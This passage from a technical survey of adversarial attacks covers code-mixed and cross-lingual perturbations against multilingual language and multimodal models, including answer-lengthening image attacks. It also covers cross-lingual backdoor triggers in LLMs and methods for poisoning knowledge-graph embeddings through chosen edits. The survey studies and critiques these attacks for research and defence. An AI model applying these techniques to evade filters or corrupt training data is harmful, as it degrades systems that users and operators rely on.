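The models still do fairly well on an average mixture, so most of the loss comes from the search. However, the unmixed scores are averages over all 15 languages, while every mixture starts from English. Models trained on English examples normally do best in English, so random mixing probably lowers scores more than the table shows. The same mismatch affects the 89.75% success rate against XLM-R large, which is the relative drop from 79.85 to 8.18, not the share of correct answers that the attack overturned.

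A model can read nearly all mixtures correctly and still have a worst-case accuracy near zero. If it misread 5% of the mixtures of a sentence, and its errors were independent, an attacker who tried 100 mixtures would have a 99.4% chance of finding at least one that it misreads. Real errors are not independent, but the attacker still needs only one failure among hundreds of attempts. The random control better estimates what an ordinary user would experience, while the worst case is more relevant to someone trying to evade a filter.

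Some of the harmful mixtures may work because the model was trained on little text in the borrowed language. Tan and Joty ran the phrase-level attack on XLM-R base with English and one other language at a time. The table lists some of their results alongside the amount of text in each language in the model's original training data.

| Borrowed language | Training text (GB) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
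|---|---|---|
| Afrikaans | 1.3 | 49.30 |
| Swahili | 1.6 | 38.54 |
| Filipino | 3.1 | 36.96 |
| Urdu | 5.7 | 42.09 |
| Hindi | 20.2 | 48.62 |
| Turkish | 20.9 | 55.76 |
| French | 56.8 | 49.00 |
| Vietnamese | 137.3 | 36.32 |
| Russian | 278.0 | 54.33 |

The model does badly on several languages with little training text, but this cannot explain all the failures. It had more text in Russian than in any other language here, yet the worst English–Russian mixtures lowered its accuracy to 54.33%, below the 65.19% for random mixtures of all the languages. Vietnamese has the lowest score despite having plenty of training text. Tan and Joty suggest this is because Vietnamese shares an alphabet with English but few words, and places adjectives differently. The model may do well on Afrikaans because the training text contains so much from related languages.

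Separating the causes for a single language would require scores for sentences wholly in that language, for random mixtures with English and for the worst mixtures. Tan and Joty report the score for random mixtures only for all languages together. The 38.54% for Swahili could therefore largely reflect gaps in the model's Swahili, since a search for words that cause errors will tend to find words the model doesn't know.

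Errors in the mixtures are another possible cause. With 13 languages, PolyGloss lowered the accuracy of XLM-R large to 6.06% without its check on word senses and to 28.28% with it. The gap may exist because many of the unchecked attacks changed the meaning, or because the check leaves only about one candidate per language. Tan and Joty conclude that the shortage of candidates had limited the attack, since accuracy fell to 8.76% when they kept the check and increased the number of languages to 31. This is plausible, although the 18 extra languages came from machine translation, which makes errors of its own. Bumblebee's aligner also makes mistakes, such as matching "the" with a Chinese possessive particle. Tan and Joty acknowledge they cannot guarantee that Bumblebee's sentences keep their meaning, so the earlier dispute over synonyms applies here too.

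### Shared words and natural mixing

The attacks also made models worse at question answering. On XQuAD, where a model finds the answer to a question in a passage, Bumblebee changed only the question, so the passage still contained the answer. The F1 score fell from 75.64 to 35.32 for XLM-R large and from 68.90 to 17.95 for XLM-R base.

A likely reason is that the models partly match words instead of comparing meanings. A model may judge that one sentence follows from another because they share many words, or look for an answer near words that appear in the question. Translating a few words removes those matches. Tan and Joty tested this without any attack by running XLM-R base on pairs of unmixed sentences, each in a different language. Its accuracy fell from 74.06% to 66.09%, close to the 65.19% for random mixtures. Broken word matches could therefore account for much of the loss from random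 mixing.

Natural code-mixing is milder than these attacks in most respects. Speakers typically combine two languages, not fifteen, and they don't choose words to confuse a model. Tan and Joty treat accuracy on the worst mixtures as an approximate lower bound on accuracy on real mixed text. A bound of 8% is too loose to predict how a model will perform for bilingual users. The paper also compares the wording of machine-made and human-made mixtures, but not the models' accuracy on them.

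Real text can also be harder than the text in the main experiments, which kept each language in its own script. Hindi speakers who mix in English often write the Hindi words in Latin letters. When Tan and Joty converted the Hindi candidates to Latin letters, XLM-R large's accuracy under attack fell from 61.35% to 41.97%.

### Training on mixed sentences

Running the full attack on every training example would take a lot of computation, so Tan and Joty produced mixed training sentences by random sampling. For each sentence they picked two languages, favouring those that appeared most often in successful attacks, and gave each phrase a 50% chance of being replaced. They made nine mixed versions of each example and trained XLM-R base for one pass over the enlarged set, which took about as many steps as the ordinary training.

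They compared the result with ordinary English training and with training on whole translated sentences. The table gives accuracy in per cent. "Old mixtures" are those Bumblebee had found for the English-trained model, and the last two columns show accuracy under new attacks on each model.

| Training data | Unmixed | Pair in two languages | Old mixtures | New attack, all XNLI languages | New attack, Filipino |
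|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 74.06 | 66.09 | 3.53 | 3.53 | 36.96 |
| English and translations | 77.25 | 72.01 | 29.44 | 7.04 | 44.37 |
| English and mixed sentences | 77.10 | 75.46 | 50.21 | 12.63 | 49.14 |

Mixed training appears to recover most of the accuracy lost on the old mixtures, but a new attack lowers the score to 12.63%. The old mixtures exploited errors specific to the earlier model, so defences need testing against attacks computed for the defended model.

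The gains are more useful against attacks that borrow from only one language. When the attack borrowed from Swahili, accuracy rose from 38.54% to 58.58%, which roughly halved the gap to accuracy on unmixed text. Accuracy also improved for Filipino, which was not in the mixed training data, so the model had not merely memorised the borrowed words. The model also lost very little accuracy when the two sentences were in different languages, which is consistent with it relying less on matching words. However, the improvement on unmixed text probably comes from the translations, since training on whole translated sentences improved that accuracy just as much.

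### Why a perturbation might cross languages

For a perturbation to transfer between languages, the model has to make similar errors in both. A shared embedding space would make this likely. Suppose that a model represents an English sentence as the vector $h_{\text{en}}$ and its translation into language $\ell$ as $h_\ell = h_{\text{en}} + d_\ell$. If the two languages are well aligned, the difference $d_\ell$ is small, and a classifier trained on English vectors also works on the translation. Now suppose that an attack shifts the English vector by $v$, far enough to produce a wrong label. If it causes the same shift in the other language, the result is

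$$h_\ell + v = h_{\text{en}} + v + d_\ell$$

This point lies close to the English vector that the model already mislabels, so the model probably mislabels the translation too. Good alignment helps both skills and perturbations transfer between languages.

Weak alignment means a large $d_\ell$. *Improving Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer Learning via Robust Training* (2021) likens this difference to an adversarial perturbation when a model's skill fails to carry over, and so applies defences such as adversarial training to the language gap. A model should make more errors on a weakly aligned language even before any attack, and a perturbation computed in English may push that language's vectors in a direction that doesn't help the attack.

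The invented scores below show how this can make an evaluation misleading. A positive score means a correct answer. The attacker computed the perturbation for English.

| Sentence | Score before | Shift | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.0 | −2.5 | −0.5 |
| Closely aligned language | 1.8 | −2.4 | −0.6 |
| Weakly aligned language, sentence A | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| Weakly aligned language, sentence B | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.6 |

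The attack makes the answers wrong in English and in the closely aligned language. It causes no new errors in the weakly aligned language, because sentence A stays correct and sentence B was already wrong. The weakly aligned language therefore looks robust when measured only by the drop in accuracy, but a shift of just over 0.3 in the right direction would make the answer for sentence A wrong.

Real models are only partly aligned. Tan and Joty plotted XLM-R base's sentence vectors in two dimensions and found that Chinese, Hindi, Thai and Urdu sentences formed separate clusters after English-only training. After mixed training, the languages were much harder to separate. The plots show that the vectors contain information about language, but such plots distort distances, so they don't show how large $d_\ell$ is.

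### Images computed in one language and tested in another

The same perturbed image can be paired with questions in different languages, which makes images convenient for testing whether an attack transfers between languages. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) ran such tests in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models*. They attacked PALO and PARROT, two open models that connect an image encoder to a language model. PALO builds on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and works in ten languages, while PARROT builds on a Qwen model of similar size and works in six. The tests covered Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, English, French, Hindi, Japanese, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish, Turkish and Urdu.

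For each image $x$, the attacker chooses an attack language $s$, with a prompt $t_s$ and a correct caption $y_s$ in that language, and computes

$$\delta_s = \arg\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x + \delta, t_s, y_s)$$

The attacker then shows the model the same altered image $x + \delta_s$ with a prompt in a different language. Malik and colleagues allowed each colour value to change by at most 8 steps out of 255, and ran 100 steps of PGD with an adaptive step size. They used 500 images each from COCO and Flickr30k, which have short captions, and 24 images with 60 questions that call for longer answers. GPT-4.1 Nano scored each answer against a reference in the same language.

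On the short captions, an attack computed in any one language lowered the scores in all the others. Even attacks computed with Bengali captions, for which the models have relatively little training data, made the English and French captions worse. To compare attack languages more precisely, Malik and colleagues also scored English captions with CIDEr, which measures overlap with human captions. Attacks computed in English did the most damage. Attacks in other well-represented languages, such as Chinese, also did a lot, while attacks in lower-resource languages did less.

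Results for longer answers were less uniform. Attacks on PARROT worked best when the attacker computed them in English or Chinese, and they also degraded answers in those two languages most. For PALO, the attack language made little difference, and perturbations computed in several lower-resource languages transferred well. Malik and colleagues suggest that long captions give the attack more words to work on, which may compensate for the model's weaker knowledge of the language.

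They attribute the transfer to a representation that the languages share. The weaker effect of Bengali attacks on English captions is consistent with weak alignment between the two languages. But a simpler explanation for the broad pattern is that the image encoder processes the picture before the language model generates any text, so a perturbation that corrupts the encoder's output will spoil the caption in every language, however poorly the languages are aligned.

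One of their examples is consistent with this. After an attack computed with Chinese captions, a model described a picture of a man with a shirt behind a yellow taxi, in long and fluent Chinese, as an elderly woman riding a bicycle on the boot of a car. Computing a perturbation that disrupts the image encoder without using any caption would test the explanation. If it damaged captions in every language about as much, a shared language space would not be needed to explain the transfer.

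Results for Bengali, Urdu and other lower-resource languages show that captioning in these languages is vulnerable too. They do not show whether it is more or less robust than captioning in English, because a model that writes poor captions from clean images has less accuracy to lose. Safety comparisons have a similar problem. Malik and colleagues found that some models gave fewer unsafe answers in lower-resource languages because they failed to understand the harmful requests.

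### Longer answers and altered speech

Attacks that waste a provider's computing time by making answers very long can also transfer between languages. In *LingoLoop Attack*, Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) computed altered images for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model using the English prompt "What is shown in this image?" With that prompt, the answers reached the limit of 2,048 tokens, or word pieces. The researchers then reused the images with other prompts. The table gives average answer lengths for four prompts that ask for a description of the picture.

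| Prompt language | Clean image (tokens) | Altered image (tokens) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, reworded | 96 | 552 | 5.7 times |
| Chinese | 118 | 682 | 5.8 times |
| French | 107 | 614 | 5.8 times |
| Japanese | 133 | 579 | 4.3 times |

Rewording the English prompt greatly weakened the attack, but also changing its language made little further difference. The images even lengthened answers to unrelated questions. When Fu and colleagues asked in English for the largest ocean on Earth, the average answer grew from 18 to 158 tokens. Much of the effect therefore does not depend on the request, which again suggests that the image itself disturbs the model in any language. Chinese, French and Japanese are all well-resourced languages, so the experiment does not test the attack under weak alignment.

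Fu and colleagues also reused part of the attack's design across languages. The attack is designed to suppress stopping most strongly after the kinds of words that usually precede the end of an answer. When the statistics on these words came from English captions, Chinese prompts produced answers averaging 962 tokens, compared with 777 when the attack treated all words alike and 994 when the statistics came from both languages.

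In speech translation, a recording is another input that several target languages can share. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks on systems in which an encoder turns the recording into a set of features, and a decoder receives these with a marker for the target language. Using white-box access to the model, Liu, Wu and colleagues altered recordings so that the translation became a sentence of the attacker's choice. To make the attack more general, they computed one perturbation against several target languages together, and they report that the chosen meaning carried over between languages. As with pictures, all the translations depend on the same encoder, so a change to its output can affect them all.

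### Why text is a poorer carrier

Translating an adversarial sentence may remove the words that the attacker chose. *Lost In Translation* (Bhandari and Chen, 2023) tested this with round-trip translation, in which a program translates a sentence into another language and back. Six leading text attacks lost their effectiveness after the round trip. Bhandari and Chen then included translation in the attack's search for changes, and the resulting sentences were more robust to translation. An attack on one language's wording therefore does not necessarily expose a weakness that other languages share.

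Machine translation allows a more direct test of whether attacks transfer between languages, because the attacker can keep the same English sentence and change only the output language. In *A Classification-Guided Approach for Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation* (2023), sentences altered to mislead an English–French system had a moderate effect on an English–German one. But the German system was a separate model, so this result reflects transfer between models as well as between languages.

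Poisoning attacks can also cross languages, but not reliably. *Char-mander Use mBackdoor! A Study of Cross-lingual Backdoor Attacks in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) reports that hidden triggers planted in one language can take effect in others. However, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, found no such transfer in the models they tested, which had 1 to 4 billion parameters.

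## Poisoning knowledge-graph embeddings

People who can edit a knowledge graph can influence any model that later trains on it. Most research on this poisoning studies link prediction on a single graph, in which a model suggests facts that are probably true but missing from the graph. The attacker usually wants the model to rank a particular true fact lower.

### How one fact affects another

A link-prediction model uses a scoring function $f(h, r, t)$ to rate how plausible a triple is from the embeddings of its head, relation and tail. For TransE, the score is the negative of the earlier distance, $-\|\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{r} - \mathbf{t}\|$, so a higher score means a more plausible triple.

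DistMult multiplies the three vectors position by position and adds up the products:

$$f_{\text{DistMult}}(h, r, t) = \sum_i h_i \, r_i \, t_i$$

A graph lists only true facts, so the training program makes false ones by replacing the head or tail of a true fact with another entity. It then adjusts the embeddings until the true facts score higher. To complete a triple such as (Karl, affiliated with, ?), the model scores every entity as the tail and ranks the results. Evaluations remove other known correct answers from the ranking.

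Each entity has a single embedding, learned from all of its facts. If an attacker adds or deletes a fact about an entity, retraining moves its embedding and changes the scores of all other triples that contain it. The attacker's target is usually a fact that is missing from the graph but that the model predicts correctly, so the attacker cannot delete it directly.

An attacker can measure the exact effect of an edit only by retraining the model, and there are too many possible edits to test them all. In YAGO3-10, a benchmark graph with 123,170 entities and 37 relations, about 4.5 million possible triples have the same tail as a given target. Running PGD on an adjacency matrix is also impractical. FB15k-237, a benchmark drawn from the collaborative database Freebase, has 14,541 entities and 237 relations, so a matrix with an entry for every possible triple would have about 50 billion entries.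 Attackers therefore need a fast way to estimate which edits matter.

### Moving an entity along the gradient

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attack against Knowledge Graph Embedding*, first work out where an entity's embedding should go and then look for edits that would push it there. For a target $(h, r, t)$, the fastest way to lower the score by moving the head is to shift its embedding by

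$$\epsilon^* = -\epsilon_h \frac{\partial f(h, r, t)}{\partial \mathbf{h}}$$

where $\epsilon_h$ sets the size of the shift. They move entities rather than relations because a relation takes part in far more facts, which makes its embedding harder to change.

The direct attack edits facts about the target's own entities. It gives each existing fact $(h, r_i, t_i)$ a score for the benefit of deleting it:

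$$\eta^- = f(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{r}_i, \mathbf{t}_i) - \lambda f(\mathbf{h} + \epsilon^*, \mathbf{r}_i, \mathbf{t}_i)$$

Suppose $\lambda$ is 1 and two facts about Karl both score 5 now. After the shift, one would score 1 and the other 4. Deleting the first has a benefit of 4 and deleting the second a benefit of 1, because the first fact does more to hold Karl's embedding in place. To choose additions, the attacker reverses the comparison and looks for false facts that would become more plausible after the shift.

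The indirect attack edits facts about entities other than the target and relies on the change spreading through the graph. A defender who checks only the facts about the target would miss it. But the embedding of an entity with many facts hardly changes when one neighbour's embedding does, so the method favours paths through entities with few facts.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues attacked 100 facts in FB15k, an older version of the Freebase benchmark, and 100 in WN18, which comes from the English dictionary database WordNet. On WN18, deleting one well-chosen fact per target lowered TransE's MRR from 0.39 to 0.11, while deleting a random one lowered it only to 0.36. On FB15k, four deletions per target lowered it only from 0.26 to 0.19. Entities in FB15k have more facts, which makes their embeddings more stable.

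The indirect attack was much weaker. Five deletions per target on WN18 lowered TransE's MRR by 0.04, but five random deletions raised it by 0.05, so chance variation between training runs may be as large as the effect. Still, MRR fell under the indirect attack for all three models on both graphs, which suggests a small real effect.

### Estimating the effect of one fact

Pezeshkpour, Tian and Singh (2019), in *Investigating Robustness and Interpretability of Link Prediction via Adversarial Modifications*, directly estimate how much a target fact's score would change after retraining. Their method, CRIAGE, adds or removes a fact $(h', r', t)$ that has the same tail as the target. It assumes the edit changes only that tail's embedding.

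Let $\mathbf{z}$ be the vector that the model computes from the target's head and relation, and $\mathbf{z}'$ the same for the new fact. In DistMult, this is the position-by-position product of the two embeddings, and the target's score is $\mathbf{z} \cdot \mathbf{t}$. Before the edit, training has brought the gradient of the loss to zero. The new fact disturbs that balance, and a first-order approximation of the new balance gives

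$$\Delta f \approx (1 - \varphi)\, \mathbf{z}^\top \left(H_t + \varphi(1 - \varphi)\, \mathbf{z}' \mathbf{z}'^\top\right)^{-1} \mathbf{z}'$$

Here $\varphi$ is the probability the model already assigns to the new fact, and $H_t$ measures how steeply the loss curves around the tail's embedding. With one-dimensional embeddings, $\mathbf{z} = 1$, $\mathbf{z}' = -1$, $\varphi = 0.2$ and $H_t = 2$, the score changes by about −0.37. If more facts constrain the tail's embedding and $H_t$ is 8, the score changes by only about −0.10. Adding a fact also has little effect when $\varphi$ is near 1, because $1 - \varphi$ is then close to zero.

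The formula makes it practical to compare the few existing facts that could be removed. For additions, CRIAGE uses gradients to find the most harmful vector $\mathbf{z}'$, and a second network converts this vector into an actual head and relation. That network recovered both correctly for 89.5% to 98.0% of test pairs. Pezeshkpour and colleagues checked the estimates on two tiny graphs by retraining after every candidate edit. The estimated and true rankings had correlations of 0.94 to 0.99, but the test covered only ten targets per graph and used ten-dimensional embeddings.

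CRIAGE's headline result is a 50.7-point drop in DistMult's Hits@1 on YAGO3-10 after adding one false fact per target. This was measured on the easiest targets, 100 that the model had ranked first by the smallest margins. Random false facts lowered Hits@1 on the same targets by 12.4 points. Across the whole test set, CRIAGE lowered Hits@1 from 37.0% to 26.9%, while random facts lowered it to 34.9%.

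The same estimate can help find errors, since a false fact should contribute little to predictions about its neighbours. Pezeshkpour and colleagues planted one false fact beside each of 100 true ones, then picked the neighbour with the least influence as the suspected error. When the planted fact had the same relation as the true one, this method found it 55% of the time, compared with 19.7% for random guessing.

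### Finding the facts behind a prediction

Instance attribution methods, developed to explain model predictions, find the training examples behind a given output. *Adversarial Attacks on Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Instance Attribution Methods* (Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues, 2021) uses these methods to choose which facts to delete.

The simplest version compares triples by their vectors. For DistMult, each triple gets the list of products $h_i r_i t_i$ before the model adds them up, and the attacker deletes the neighbouring fact whose list is most similar to the target's. Another version compares the gradients that two triples produce, on the principle that facts that push the parameters in the same direction support each other. The most expensive version, the influence function, also accounts for the curvature of the loss over all parameters:

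$$\phi(z, x) = \nabla_\theta L(z)^\top H^{-1} \nabla_\theta L(x)$$

where $z$ is the target, $x$ a training fact and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives. To add a fact instead, the attacker takes the most influential one and replaces one of its entities with the least similar entity in the graph.

Bhardwaj and colleagues attacked 100 targets that each model had ranked first, with one edit per target. Besides TransE and DistMult, they tested ComplEx, which extends DistMult to complex numbers, and ConvE, a neural network. WN18RR is a revision of WN18. The MRR started at 1.00, and the table gives its value after deletions. "Attribution" is the best of their seven methods.

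| Graph | Model | Random deletion nearby | Best earlier attack | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WN18RR | DistMult | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.25 |
| WN18RR | ComplEx | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.28 |
| WN18RR | ConvE | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.17 |
| WN18RR | TransE | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| FB15k-237 | DistMult | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| FB15k-237 | ComplEx | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| FB15k-237 | ConvE | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
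| FB15k-237 | TransE | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.63 |

The paper claims that its attacks increase the loss of MRR by up to 62% over the baselines. This figure appears to describe DistMult on WN18RR, where the best attribution method removed 75% of the MRR and random deletion removed 13%, a gap of 62 percentage points. The gap over CRIAGE, the best earlier attack on that model, is 48 points. On FB15k-237 it is 3 points. Against TransE, the direct deletion attack of Zhang, Zheng and colleagues was slightly better than the paper's attacks on both graphs.

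Even random deletions from anywhere in the graph lowered DistMult's MRR on FB15k-237 from 1.00 to 0.68, although they removed at most 100 of 272,115 training triples. The likely reason is that the chosen targets were all triples the original model ranked first, and a retrained model probably wouldn't rank them all first even on unchanged data. It is therefore better to measure an attack against random deletion than against the original MRR of 1.00.

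WN18RR has fewer facts per entity, so a single deletion can remove much of the support for a prediction. Additions to WN18RR did much less damage. The best attribution method lowered DistMult's MRR only to 0.89, compared with 0.99 for random additions.

### Raising a decoy

An attacker can also lower a true answer's rank by raising a false answer above it. When Pezeshkpour and colleagues chose edits that raised the runner-up, DistMult's Hits@1 on WN18 fell from 93.1% to 79.2%. Edits meant to lower the correct answer's score reduced Hits@1 only to 86.4%. They explain that no existing facts support the false answer, so its score is easier to change.

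*Poisoning Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Relation Inference Patterns* (Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues, 2021) bases its attack on this idea. For a target $(h, r, t)$, the attacker picks a decoy $(h, r, t')$ with a different tail. Adding the decoy itself would not help in these experiments, because the evaluation excludes known facts from the ranking. The attacker instead adds facts from which the model will infer the decoy.

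Models make such inferences from patterns among relations. If a relation is symmetric, as "married to" is, then $(t', r, h)$ implies $(h, r, t')$. If two relations are inverses, as "owns" and "owned by" are, then a fact using one implies the reversed fact using the other. Composition combines two facts. For example, where a person lives and what language is spoken there suggest which language the person speaks.

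DistMult applies symmetry to every relation, because the order of multiplication doesn't affect the result. Suppose that a fraud-detection model has two-dimensional embeddings, with Karl at $(1, 1)$, Joe at $(1, 0.5)$, Bob at $(0.6, 0.2)$ and the relation "affiliated with" at $(1, 2)$. The target is Karl's affiliation with Joe, a known criminal, and the decoy is an affiliation with Bob, who is not under suspicion:

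$$f(\text{Karl}, r, \text{Joe}) = 1 \cdot 1 \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot 2 \cdot 0.5 = 2$$

$$f(\text{Karl}, r, \text{Bob}) = 1 \cdot 1 \cdot 0.6 + 1 \cdot 2 \cdot 0.2 = 1$$

The attacker adds the reversed fact (Bob, affiliated with, Karl), which also scores 1. Training now pushes that score up. The score's gradient with respect to Bob's embedding is the product of the other two embeddings, $(1, 2)$. Moving Bob's embedding by 0.25 times this gradient, with everything else fixed, gives $(0.85, 0.70)$.

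| Triple | Role | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Karl, affiliated with, Joe) | Target | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| (Bob, affiliated with, Karl) | Added fact | 1.00 | 2.25 |
| (Karl, affiliated with, Bob) | Decoy | 1.00 | 2.25 |

The decoy now ranks above the target, although nobody added it to the graph. In real training, Karl's embedding would also move. A step of the same proportion would take it to $(1.15, 1.10)$, raising the score for Joe to 2.25 and the score for Bob to 2.52, so the decoy would still rank higher.

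The reversed fact works differently in TransE, where $(\text{Bob}, r, \text{Karl})$ pulls Karl's embedding towards $\mathbf{Bob} + \mathbf{r}$. The score for Joe depends on Karl's embedding being close to $\mathbf{Joe} - \mathbf{r}$, so the added fact can lower that score by pulling the embedding away. It doesn't necessarily make the decoy more plausible.

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested several ways to pick decoys, including the false answer ranked just below the target and the entity least similar to the true answer. On WN18RR, the best symmetry attack lowered DistMult's MRR on the targets from 0.90 to 0.57. Random additions near the targets lowered it to 0.86, and the attack by Zhang, Zheng and colleagues to 0.82. Bhardwaj and colleagues report that their attacks outperformed earlier ones in all cases, but two of the eight comparisons, TransE on WN18RR and ComplEx on FB15k-237, are ties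 to two decimal places.

The other patterns were less useful. Inverse relations had been removed from both benchmarks, so the inversion attack had little effect. When Bhardwaj and colleagues ran it on WN18, which still has them, it was the best attack on ComplEx. The composition attack backfired on TransE, raising the targets' MRR on WN18RR from 0.36 to 0.53, probably because the model learned a pattern from the added facts that improved its other predictions too.

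### Damaging predictions in general

Unlike a targeted attacker, who chooses which prediction to spoil, an untargeted attacker wants to make the model worse overall. They don't know which facts users will ask about, so they can't focus their edits on one entity.

Randomly corrupting training data gives a baseline for untargeted attacks. In *Performance Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Embedding Approaches under Non-adversarial Attacks*, Kapoor, Sharma and colleagues (2024) tested five models on five graphs, replacing the head or relation in 1% to 64% of the training examples. On four of the graphs, most models performed clearly worse only when at least 32% of the examples were corrupted, although two models lost accuracy on FB15k-237 from 8%. Corruption had little effect on NELL-995-h100, a graph that software extracted from web pages. Small amounts of corruption sometimes improved results,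 perhaps by discouraging the models from memorising their training data. The same team followed this with *Robustness Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Embedding Models Under Non-targeted Attacks* (2025).

Kapoor and colleagues also tried flipping labels, which was far more destructive, mainly because of how they counted changes. Each example in their training set-up consists of a head and a relation, with a label of 1 for each correct tail and 0 for every other entity. Inverting one example therefore marks nearly every entity as correct. On WN18RR, this adds more than 40,000 false facts to a graph with 86,835 training triples. Inverting 0.1% of examples adds about 3.5 million, so the result is weak evidence of what a few edits to a graph could do.

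An attacker can do more damage than random edits would by using regularities in the graph. In *Untargeted Adversarial Attack on Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, Zhao, Lin and Chen (2024) used learned logical rules to choose edits that damage predictions across a set of unknown test facts. They found that the robustness of models based on graph neural networks or rules depends on how densely connected the graph is. NCRL, which predicts links from rules, was especially vulnerable to added false facts that led it to learn bad rules.

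### Using scores to choose triples

Memariani, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Turns Against You*, choose edits using only plausibility scores, which a prediction service might return to its users. They train a surrogate model for 100 passes over the data, score every training triple with it and sort the triples by score into ten equal bins. They then pick triples at random from one bin and replace the head, relation or tail of each with a random alternative. They edit 2%, 4% or 6% of the training triples.

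They tested eight models on five graphs and repeated each setting with six random seeds. They report 9,792 experiments, but counting ten bins, a random baseline and an unpoisoned run for every combination gives 8,160. A sixth graph would bring the total to 9,792.

On the three dense graphs, the most harmful edits usually came from the middle-to-upper bins, often the seventh to ninth. Edits from the top bin were less consistently harmful. Memariani and colleagues suggest that many other facts support the triples in that bin, so the model doesn't depend on any one of them. On the two sparse graphs, edits from lower bins often did more damage, though the pattern varied between models. A low-scoring triple may still be one of the few facts about a rare entity.

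The table shows the reported loss in MRR, in per cent, averaged over the eight models. For the score-based attack, the average uses each model's result from the bin with the largest loss.

| Graph | Triples per entity | Random, 2% | Worst bin, 2% | Random, 6% | Worst bin, 6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KINSHIP | 102.8 | 3.3 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 13.4 |
| UMLS | 48.4 | 4.7 | 6.7 | 13.5 | 15.5 |
| FB15k-237 | 21.3 | 2.6 | 5.4 | 6.3 | 9.2 |
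| NELL-995-h100 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 7.1 | 6.9 | 12.2 |
| WN18RR | 2.3 | 3.7 | 10.3 | 13.7 | 19.4 |

The largest loss was 44.5%, for the DualE model on WN18RR with 6% of triples changed. Random edits alone caused a 30.9% loss for that model.

Comparing the worst of ten bins with one random baseline favours the attack, because the largest of ten noisy results tends to be high even if the bins are equally harmful. Some of the results are clearly noisy, since random corruption reduced the model Keci's MRR on FB15k-237 by 11.9% at a budget of 4% but by only 9.3% at 6%. The random baseline did more damage than all ten bins in 5 of 120 comparisons, whereas we would expect about 11, or one in eleven, if the choice of bin made no difference.

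The pattern across bins is better evidence that scores help. Memariani and colleagues compared each bin with the baseline over matched seeds, and on the dense graphs the statistically significant losses clustered in the upper bins. Some of the 1,200 tests would reach significance by chance, but chance wouldn't make them cluster. An attacker could use this pattern to ignore roughly half of a dense graph's triples. But the reported losses are for the most harmful bin, and an attacker would have to test the attack on the victim first to find it.

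The experiments don't establish whether edits chosen using one model's scores also harm another model. Memariani and colleagues use the surrogate in place of the victim's scoring service, but they don't name the surrogate's design or compare results when the two models share a design with results when they don't. The most harmful bins also varied between models on the same graph. Some damage could still transfer because a false triple is bad training data for any model, but random edits have that effect too.

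### Access and editing rights

The attacks in Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, Pezeshkpour and colleagues, and both Bhardwaj papers use the victim model's embeddings to choose edits. A company would normally keep an internal model's embeddings private. If the graph is public, an attacker could train a surrogate model on it, but the attack would then depend on whether edits chosen using the surrogate also work against the victim, which the main experiments in these papers don't measure.

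*Adversarial Explanations for Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Betz, Meilicke and Stuckenschmidt, 2022) describes an attack that needs only the training data. It learns logical rules from the graph, finds the most confident explanation for a target prediction, and removes or modifies one of the facts in that explanation. *Unifying Post-hoc Explanations of Knowledge Graph Completions* (2025) illustrates the rule learner with a rule predicting that Alice speaks Dutch because she lives in the Netherlands and the language of the Netherlands is Dutch. An attacker could suppress that prediction by changing either fact. The attack doesn't depend on a particular model, and Betz and colleagues take their results to suggest that symbolic rules can partly explain embedding models. Edits aimed at regularities that several models rely on should affect all of those models.

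Editing rights are a more plausible assumption. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues note that Freebase took some of its content from user-submitted wiki contributions, and Memariani and colleagues consider open graphs that outsiders can edit and that developers periodically use for retraining. To affect the model, an edit must survive until someone copies the graph for training. The experiments don't test this, because they apply all the edits to a fixed benchmark, where no other editor can reverse them.

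The two kinds of attack also differ in the number of edits. A targeted attack may need only one edit per prediction, while changing 2% of FB15k-237 means altering more than 5,400 triples, and changing 2% of a graph with 100 million triples would mean altering two million. Memariani and colleagues replace entities and relations at random, which can produce nonsensical triples, such as one that gives a profession as a person's birthplace. A program that checks entity types could catch many of these. Plausible false facts would be harder to spot, and Memariani and colleagues propose using the model's own scores to select them in future work.

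When software builds the graph from documents, an attacker may not need permission to edit the graph, because false statements in those documents can become false triples.

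## The structural attack on cross-lingual entity alignment

An attack on link prediction edits one graph to change what a model predicts about it. An alignment model compares two graphs, so an attacker can edit either or both, and succeeds when matching entities no longer have the most similar embeddings. Zhang and colleagues describe their attack, EAA, as the first on this task. It uses white-box access to a trained alignment model to add and delete links in both graphs. It does not change the entities' names and attributes or the seed pairs.

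### The loss that the attacker raises

The attack starts from a general form of the loss that alignment models minimise in training:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{(i,j) \in D} \log \sigma\left(\mathbf{e}_i^1 \cdot \mathbf{e}_j^2\right) + \sum_{(i',j') \notin D} \log \sigma\left(\mathbf{e}_{i'}^1 \cdot \mathbf{e}_{j'}^2\right)$$

$D$ is the set of seed pairs, $\mathbf{e}_i^1$ is the embedding of entity $i$ in the first graph, and $\mathbf{e}_j^2$ is the embedding of entity $j$ in the second. The dot is the inner product, which multiplies two vectors position by position and adds the results, so it is large when two long vectors point the same way. The sigmoid function $\sigma$, $1/(1+e^{-x})$, turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A seed pair with an inner product of 2 adds 0.13 to the loss, and one with an inner product of −2 adds 2.13. The second sum penalises pairs that don't match but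 have similar embeddings.

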